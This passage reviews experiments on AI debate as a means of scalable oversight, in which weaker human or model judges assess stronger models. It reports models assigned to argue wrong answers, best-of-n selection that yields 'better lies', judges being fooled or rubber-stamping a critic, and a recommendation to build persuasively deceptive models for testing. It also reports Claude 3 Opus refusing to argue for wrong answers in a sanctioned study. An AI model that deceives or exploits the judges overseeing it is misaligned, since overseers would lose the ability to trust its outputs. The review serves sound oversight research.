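The researchers hired 30 people through an annotation company, trained them on easier questions and kept 21 who usually agreed with the other judges and explained their decisions well. They did not use the answer key to choose them, because an overseer of a superhuman model would not have one. In the main test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions and never learned whether they were right.

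| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only (naive) | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the story | 89% (earlier QuALITY readers) | 92.5% |

Human judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same margin as in the NYU debates between people, but with more data. Khan and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the static forms and p = 0.048 for the interactive ones. The experiment used only 47 questions, but the researchers had already run seven smaller batches on other questions. Judges of static debates were right 86% to 92% of the time in each batch, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both.

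The 28-point gain over the naive baseline is less certain. Judges answered without help on a separate set of 24 questions after the main test, so the two figures come from different questions. They also scored 60% on stories they had never seen, which suggests that the wording of some options hints at the correct answer.

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, which surprised the researchers. Michael and colleagues had thought open-ended exchange was one of the main reasons live debate worked when the 2022 experiments had not. But judges of static debates read a fixed text, as the judges did in October 2022, and still did well. This makes the hidden story, or the weaker baseline, a more likely explanation. The comparison doesn't show whether debaters lie less when the judge can ask for another round, because nobody in this study could extend a debate.

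Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, for much the same reasons as at NYU. In 74% of the failed consultancies, they could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose its quotes badly, often repeating old ones when the story contained a decisive line. The debaters' limited skill was therefore still reducing accuracy.

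Judges of debates tended to be underconfident. Keeping only the judgments from static debates made with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Combining the answers of up to six judges per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several arguments for each turn and used only the best one. With 16 candidates, a turn went as follows:

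1. The debater, who has the story, writes 16 arguments for its assigned answer.
2. A second model, which has not seen the story, reads each argument next to a placeholder reply in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is better.
3. The second model gives a probability that the debater's answer is correct.
4. The argument with the highest probability goes into the debate, and the rest are discarded.

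This procedure doesn't use the correct answer, so it could be applied to questions nobody can answer. The researchers also tried having another model criticize a draft and the debater revise it, but this made debaters less persuasive than choosing among many drafts did.

They made 20 debaters from four models by varying the amount of selection and revision, and had them compete in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

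1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 candidates had a rating of 141, averaged over several judges, on a scale where plain Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, was set to zero. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore win about 69% of its debates against Claude 2.1, counting both those where it argues for the correct answer and those where it argues for the wrong one.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating. In contrast, consultants selected in the same way persuaded the judge more often, and the judge's accuracy fell.

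Khan and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train these models to be helpful and honest, so their first attempts at defending a wrong answer are poor. Selecting among their attempts then yields better lies. Nobody rebuts those lies in a consultancy, but in a debate the honest side also improves, and in these experiments it improved more than the dishonest side. Michael and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

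The evidence comes mostly from model judges. Human judges were less accurate in the one batch with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any batch with GPT-4 debaters. Selection within a single model had no visible effect on human judges. The first batch used GPT-4 without any selection, and its judges were already in the 86% to 92% range, although each batch had different questions. People were about equally accurate with the two weak debaters, even though model judges rated them 139 points apart, so people and models evidently find different arguments persuasive.

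Choosing the best of 16 drafts also puts only mild pressure on a debater compared with training. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains stopped at 16 drafts. The model that chose the arguments was usually also the judge, and when the two were different models, accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The trend did hold when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 judged the tournament debates.

The researchers chose their prompts by how often a debater won, and warn against choosing them by the judge's accuracy. Models assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when told not to. A concession makes the judge's task trivial, so a prompt that encourages concessions will raise accuracy without providing evidence on whether debate works.

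### Quotes, prose and the hidden story

The study also included the quotes-only comparison that Michael and colleagues lacked, though only with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. Judges were most accurate when experts gave only quotes, much less accurate when experts gave both quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues conclude that any prose helps the side with the wrong answer. They kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read and because models work that way in practice.

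These judges benefited from seeing verified evidence chosen by opposing debaters, but the debaters' explanations of it made them less accurate. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5 became markedly worse after that. No one ran the quotes-only condition with human judges, who may be better than GPT-4-Turbo at using a rebuttal.

Debate also failed to help when no information was hidden from the judge. In earlier trials, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard question sets. It did better by answering directly on all except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters did not improve the answers of Claude 2, a weaker judge, on sets such as MMLU. On GPQA, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 reasoned too poorly to use the debates, and recommended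 trying again with the next generation of models.

They add that the result depends on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent an entire alternative story that supports the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Judges who cannot program

The NYU group wanted to know whether debate can also help judges who are less skilled than the debaters, so it asked people with no programming experience to judge claims about computer code. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots. Judges saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, one of which GPT-4 had invented to look plausible. They had to decide which output the function would produce, and could search the web. Five people who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues each took part in two debates and two consultancies per pilot.

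| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the code | HumanEval (short exercises) | APPS (harder, interview-level problems) |
| Experts | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

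Both errors in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that looks as if it converts a number to another base. The function as printed subtracts the base where a conversion would divide by it, so for 8 in base 3 it returns 222 instead of 22. Someone has to trace it step by step to notice.

The researchers abandoned the project because consultancy had done so well, not because debate had done worse. Ten sessions per cell are far too few to show that consultancy was better than debate. The researchers wanted to simulate an AI system that understands something its judge does not and can exploit this, and they used consultancy to check the simulation. If a lone model arguing for a wrong answer cannot fool people who know nothing about programming, the experiment doesn't contain the danger that debate is meant to counter.

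The models argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. One consultant had to defend the claim that a function counting sentences that begin with the word "I" returns 1 for the input "Hello world". It said that the input met the condition in a metaphorical sense. The judge had asked for specific evidence and concluded that there was none. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, but only 65.6% when the consultant argued for it. They learned more from a bad lie than from an honest explanation they could not follow, as had the judges who questioned GPT-4 in 2023.

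The researchers tried to get models to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part whenever the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so they removed the hints. They also gave the model arguing for the wrong answer a doctored record of the program's execution, so that it would have concrete values to cite. On easy questions, Opus knew the answer and often refused or changed sides. On hard questions, it argued for wrong answers more readily, but the model with the correct answer made many more mistakes. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which both sides argued competently.

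The judges also made little use of the search engine, averaging 0.8 to 2.3 searches per session depending on the pilot and protocol. Some searched for variable names, not knowing that the programmer had made them up. A skilled liar could invent rules of Python that are false but consistent with each other, and a judge who cannot program could only discover the lie by looking them up.

Calling the setting invalid is reasonable given what the researchers wanted to study, but dropping settings in which people see through a consultant leaves ones that tend to favor debate. The results then apply to models that lie well, not to the models the researchers had. The pilots also had no naive baseline, and one judge reported working out the computation without help. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* recommends deliberately building models that deceive persuasively, for instance by starting from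 one not trained against lying.

### Judges who begin with an opinion

Experiments with unfamiliar stories could not test Irving and Askell's warning about biased judges. Two later studies recruited people who already held opinions on the subject.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports on 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptical of those views. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. People with mainstream views could also get these claims wrong. For example, someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds questioning and hearing from either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The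 study collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the skeptics more accurate, so final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by about 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 points for skeptics. The researchers emphasize that mainstream judges benefited most, based on this comparison. For skeptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy could easily be chance (p = 0.2 in the text, although a chart caption in the same paper gives p < 0.01).

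Debate also left judges better calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and a judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

These results do not show that debate remains reliable when a debater exploits a judge's bias. The debaters did not know what their human judges believed and had not been selected or trained to exploit those beliefs. The researchers did tell debaters the judges' views in one experiment with model judges, where GPT-4o played people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The result looks encouraging for automated oversight, although GPT-4o was judging copies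 of itself on a topic it had probably read a lot about.

### Unfamiliar technology and a balanced sample

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. No specialists checked the statements. The analysis included 507 people in five conditions, and each person saw a single debate or consultancy.

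Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements that fit the two general answers. In this example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. After stating their confidence, participants either read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, and then answered the specific question again. They were told not to look anything up.

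| | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The gain from debate is significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests), and consultancy made no detectable difference. The starting accuracy of 41.3% depends on how the sample was built, so it doesn't estimate what the public knows. Carro and colleagues removed some responses at random so that about half of the judges in each condition would hold the false general belief. Each false specific statement follows from that belief, so people who held it were right only 20% of the time at first, compared with 62% for the others. A sample with fewer mistaken people would have started higher and had less room to improve. In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 20.0%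 to 44.4% among those with the false belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the rest. Neither change is significant by itself.

The final result, 53 correct answers out of 92, is also low. It is compatible with a true accuracy between about 47% and 68%, and guessing between two options gives 50%. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% with much weaker debaters. The tasks differ in many ways, but it seems especially important that Opus 4.5 could assert whatever suited its side, while the judges had no verified quotes and were not allowed to search. A judge who had never heard of Concorde therefore could not tell which debater had invented the facts.

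The last two columns of the table show that debate's advantage over consultancy came from misleading fewer people who were right at the start. Debate misled 4 of 38 such people (11%), while consultancy misled 18 of 41 (44%). Debate was no better at correcting mistakes. It corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%), and consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41%). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found the same pattern. Among the judges who were most confident at first, 13% of correct answers became wrong after a debate and 27% after a consultancy, while the two protocols did not differ significantly in how many errors they corrected.

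This follows largely from the design of the baseline. A judge who starts with the right answer has about an even chance of meeting a consultant who argues against it, with nobody there to defend it, whereas in a debate one side always defends it. Judges would need that defense much less often if the consultant were usually right.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. In one condition, 89 people read a debate on one question about a technology and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the final figure does not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The claim rests on final accuracy being nearly the same as in the ordinary debate condition, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.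 The experiment was too small to detect even a substantial loss, so it does not establish whether any benefit carried over.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one. They used existing data to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted the majority's answer as the group's. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028).

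A majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. Voting therefore lowers the starting accuracy and raises the final one. The final accuracy is more useful, and it is what one would expect from combining three independent opinions.

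Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people read a debate and then talked in a chat room with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, but none of these changes was significant.

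### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, and the results varied by model. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since one model did correct its judgments.

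GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time when asked directly, without a debate, while people who had read a debate were right 57.6% of the time. On these questions, a person would have done much better by copying either model's direct answer. Debate would be useful here only if there were some reason to distrust that answer, and the experiment gives none.

To give some model judges mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so they may have been following the first instruction more than weighing the arguments.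 Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief.

Panels of three or seven model judges were not reliably more accurate than single judges, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to a wrong answer. Discussion helped only when the panel contained different models with different personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven. In those panels, minority members who were wrong switched to the correct answer 27.8% of the time, while those who were right abandoned it 11.1% of the time. In panels of seven identical models, minority members switched 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when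 they were wrong.

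## Language models as judges of debates

The human judgments in the study by Khan and colleagues took annotators more than a thousand hours. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to compare debate with other protocols on nine tasks instead of one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), they replaced human judges with weaker language models, which cost less and made the experiments faster to run. The study used about five million model calls.

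Model judges also allow cleaner comparisons. Someone who has judged a debate about a question cannot then judge a consultancy about the same question without remembering the debate. A model keeps no memory between sessions, so it can answer every question under every protocol, and researchers can compare the results question by question. They can also choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters, which they cannot do with people.

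Model judges, however, may be able to answer the questions without a debate. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time on the technology questions of Carro and colleagues before it read any debate. A high score after a debate is therefore little evidence that the debate helped, unless researchers also measure the score before it. Model judges' habits also differ from those of human judges. The model judges of Kenton and colleagues often favored an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than under other protocols. Judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described a model judge that had sided with the AI arguing to it about 90% of the time.

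Kenton and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers tune chat models to answer questions directly and test them on benchmarks that ask for direct answers, so the models get little training in weighing opposed arguments. People and models can also react differently to the same arguments. Khan's human judges were right after 88% of debates and the model judges after 76%.

### Anthropic's test with Claude 2

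In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic tested whether models at the level of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from that year, were good enough for debate research. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the experiments and the plan behind them, which Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted for both Anthropic and NYU.

The plan departs from the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed at OpenAI. It doesn't require a tree of claims, and the judge reads the whole exchange instead of ruling on one narrow dispute. The debaters and judge are supposed to discover good norms by training against each other, and the judge learns from questions whose answers the experimenters know. A debate may also end undecided if neither side makes a complete case, so that an obfuscated argument doesn't force the judge to make a wrong decision.

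Radhakrishnan used QuALITY questions with two options, hid the story from the judge and had software verify the debaters' quotes. Khan and colleagues later did the same. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single argument, without seeing the other's, and try to anticipate objections. This makes the protocol a form of double consultancy, except that the model was later trained to beat an opponent.

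Before any training, Radhakrishnan checked that the model could argue reasonably for both right and wrong answers, that picking the most convincing of several drafts made it win more often, and that a judge who saw the arguments did better than a "blind" judge who saw only the question and options. All three held well enough for him to move on to reinforcement learning. The debater wrote an argument for each answer, and the more strongly the judge preferred one answer, the higher the reward for its argument and the lower the reward for the other. In the final experiment, he trained the judge at the same time, on 1,586 questions with known answers.

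On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A blind judge trained on the same questions stayed at about 67%, so the advantage of having the arguments grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. The blind judge still beat the 50% expected from guessing, so Claude 2 must have picked up hints from the wording of the options or known something about the stories from its training data.

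Training also made the debater more persuasive, and selecting among drafts added to the effect. However, the judge was not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger, and it did much worse when one was stronger than the other. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of a clear improvement might reflect the limits of Claude 2, and concluded that the protocol showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting". The experiment shows that a judge that can't see a story benefits from two debaters that can. It can't show whether rebuttals help, because the debaters never answered each other, and it did not compare debate with a single consultant.

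He thought the most urgent need was for more tasks, including some in which the judge is less capable than the debaters, not just less informed. A gap in capability is closer to what people will face with superhuman systems, but he expected hidden-text tasks to be easier to get working with the models he had.

### A forty-question replication

Anthony Fleming, a participant in an introductory AI alignment course, reran Khan's experiment on a small scale using the researchers' published code. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, he reports that the run took about four hours and cost around $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, including the judge, and wrote only one draft per turn.

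| Protocol | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant arguing for the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 34 | 85% |

Fleming gives the average for consultancy as 57.5%, but his own counts come to 52 correct out of 80, or 65%. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 17.5 points, not 25. As in the original study, the judge was most accurate with debate, then with consultancy, then without help. Letting the judge ask questions seemed to lower accuracy in this run, whereas Fleming notes that it tended to raise accuracy slightly in the original. The difference here was three answers. The test had 40 questions, so the true accuracy after debate could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%.

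The judge sided with the consultant in 66 of 80 sessions. It was more accurate with a truthful consultant than with the story itself, presumably because it accepted nearly everything the consultant told it. Debate's advantage is therefore partly due to the weak baseline. The replication confirms that the published code produces the published pattern without selecting persuasive arguments. Since it reuses the dataset, the prompts and the model, it can't show how far the pattern extends beyond them.

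### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues tested that directly. They converted nine existing question sets to two-option questions and took 128 from each. In three of the sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer.

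In five other sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability. These sets were MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), the ordinary version of GPQA, and one set each on school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth set, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge also saw.

Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in all the main experiments. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates lasted three rounds, and for each turn the debater chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Each consultant argued once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one.

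Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on both kinds of text task. The paper contradicts itself about whether the difference on the image questions is statistically significant. How debate compared with a judge answering the question alone depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked.

When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than without one, and Gemma did about the same. All of them did best when they could read the text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information better when reading it directly than through someone else's arguments.

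When nothing was hidden, debate did not reliably help:

- Gemma 7B did worse after debates than when answering directly.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse.

The researchers consider the middle two results the most relevant to scalable oversight because they think Gemma was too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was not weaker than the debaters. That is a sensible reading, but the gain was significant in only one of the four comparisons, and barely so. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

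The mistakes also differed from those at NYU, where judges who chose wrongly had often received a poor case from the honest debater. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge did not use this. In another 12 failed debates, on TruthfulQA, half of the questions were ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. The same tactic had caused problems in OpenAI's physics debates.

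Most changes to the procedure made little difference. One round of debate worked as well as three, and selecting among four drafts did not measurably help. The researchers call these two results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Judges who wrote out their reasoning before deciding did no better and sometimes did worse, possibly because they relied on their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judgments, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's study and appeared mainly when the text was hidden.

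### When the expert chooses the answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, because a consultant with an assigned answer is an easy baseline to beat. They used the sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was correct 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden text, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on the image questions. They did the same for debates, treating the debater with the model's own answer as the protagonist and the other debater as the challenger.

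In this comparison, debate was no longer better overall. When the text was hidden, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the remaining tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with the two, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate's one advantage was that judges rejected the model's wrong answers much more often when a challenger opposed them, though they also rejected more of its right ones.

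Which of these matters more depends on how the judgments are used. Overall accuracy matters more if people only want an answer. But if the judgments are used as training rewards, a judge that accepts everything reinforces the model's mistakes.

Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako gave the debaters still more freedom in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026). Their models wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from colored grids. The judge could decide that both debaters were right or that both were wrong. The judges were smaller versions of the debaters. For example, GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini.

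Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with a matching consultancy in 16 setups. Debate was worse in 11 and better in one. In nearly every setup, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions without any arguments. The worst failures occurred when neither solution was correct. In programming debates between two incorrect GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge's verdicts were right only 11% of the time, compared with 62% after two separate consultancies. The researchers think that a judge that sees two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. This was true in most earlier experiments, because the experimenters always gave one debater the correct answer.

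The only favorable sign for debate came when debaters chose the best of four speeches, which improved debate but not consultancy on the puzzles. When a single debater's solution was under discussion, this selection raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1% and lowered its accuracy after consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the programming tasks, where the debaters solved most problems anyway, two comparisons went slightly in the opposite direction.

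### A critic that may agree

Later in 2026 the same researchers found more favorable results with a different procedure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Naman Goyal have one model, the proposer, write a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Both may then speak again before a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* covers the same study and adds mathematics problems.

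The main measure is macro-F1, which penalizes a judge that approves everything. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict and what share of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

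| Task | Debater and judge | Macro-F1, debate | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, solution only | Accuracy gain over consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 |
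| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

The accuracy gains are statistically significant in five rows and not in the other three, where they are 1.5 points or less. Part of debate's advantage in mathematics comes from a weak baseline. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with a debate, and the consultant's explanations made it less accurate by persuading it to accept wrong solutions.

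Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the rows to two conditions. The critic has to recognize wrong solutions better than the judge does without a critic, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the code and puzzle experiments, both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and failed for the two that did not. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, which they formed after seeing the results from five pairs of models.

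The explanation also makes the judge less important than it seems. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues report in their post that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. The Qwen3.5-35B judge found 87.5% of what it should have found when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong, although the questions the critic got wrong were probably harder. They suspect that judges largely rubber-stamped the critic, despite instructions to check for themselves. This seems to conflict with the high rates of checking in the preprint, but a judge can check superficially and still adopt the critic's verdict.

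Where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first comment gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent review by a stronger model therefore provides the benefit with less computation.

A commenter whom the researchers call Julian, apparently Julian Michael, objected that the setup is a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The critic has no reason to mislead the judge, he argued, and scalable oversight has to work even when a model has such a reason. He also worried that macro-F1 favors debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often. The researchers replied with the accuracy figures in the table and with another measure that doesn't credit judges for guessing, and the five gains remained. They agreed that the setup was not adversarial and intend to test both kinds of debate in training.

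Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no published technique had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Elasky and colleagues have since beaten open consultancy with model judges, but their method adds a second honest opinion from a model more capable than the judge.

### Picking the answer that wins

A judge's accuracy only indirectly measures what training on its verdicts would do. *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), a post by the research group Arcadia Alignment, simulates this training without changing any model. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. After each resulting exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated which solutions would win if each player chose the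 best of several options, and how often those solutions were correct.

Without a critic, programming solutions selected for the judge's approval convinced the judge more often but were correct less often, as one would expect if a model had learned to exploit its judge. On ARC-AGI puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic stopped the decline in accuracy on the programming problems and helped with formal proofs. A round of replies improved the programming and puzzle results further but made the proofs worse.

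The researchers also let the critic choose its most damaging critiques, which brings the setup closer to Irving and colleagues' game between two optimizing players. This critic did not do measurably better or worse than an ordinary one. The main tests used only 28 questions, at roughly $500 each, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. They also suspect that critics may not need to compete until the proposer can fool an ordinary critic.

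### Resolving disagreements by cooperation

If a critic's honest opinion provides most of the benefit, the experts may not need to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a procedure borrowed from human mediation. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, names the point their disagreement depends on, and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns, and then the judge answers. In the debate condition, each model must defend its first answer throughout.

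Jiang and colleagues took questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by specialists. They used two pairs of experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only questions that exactly one expert in a pair answered correctly, 620 in all. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

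| Procedure | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate expert alone | 64.6% |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy by almost 30 points, but they would have gained about as much by learning the experts' two answers and picking one at random. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy after debates was 33% to 44%, worse than picking at random. Debate did better than double consultancy in only four of the 12 combinations of experts, questions and judge, although Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive procedures generally did better.

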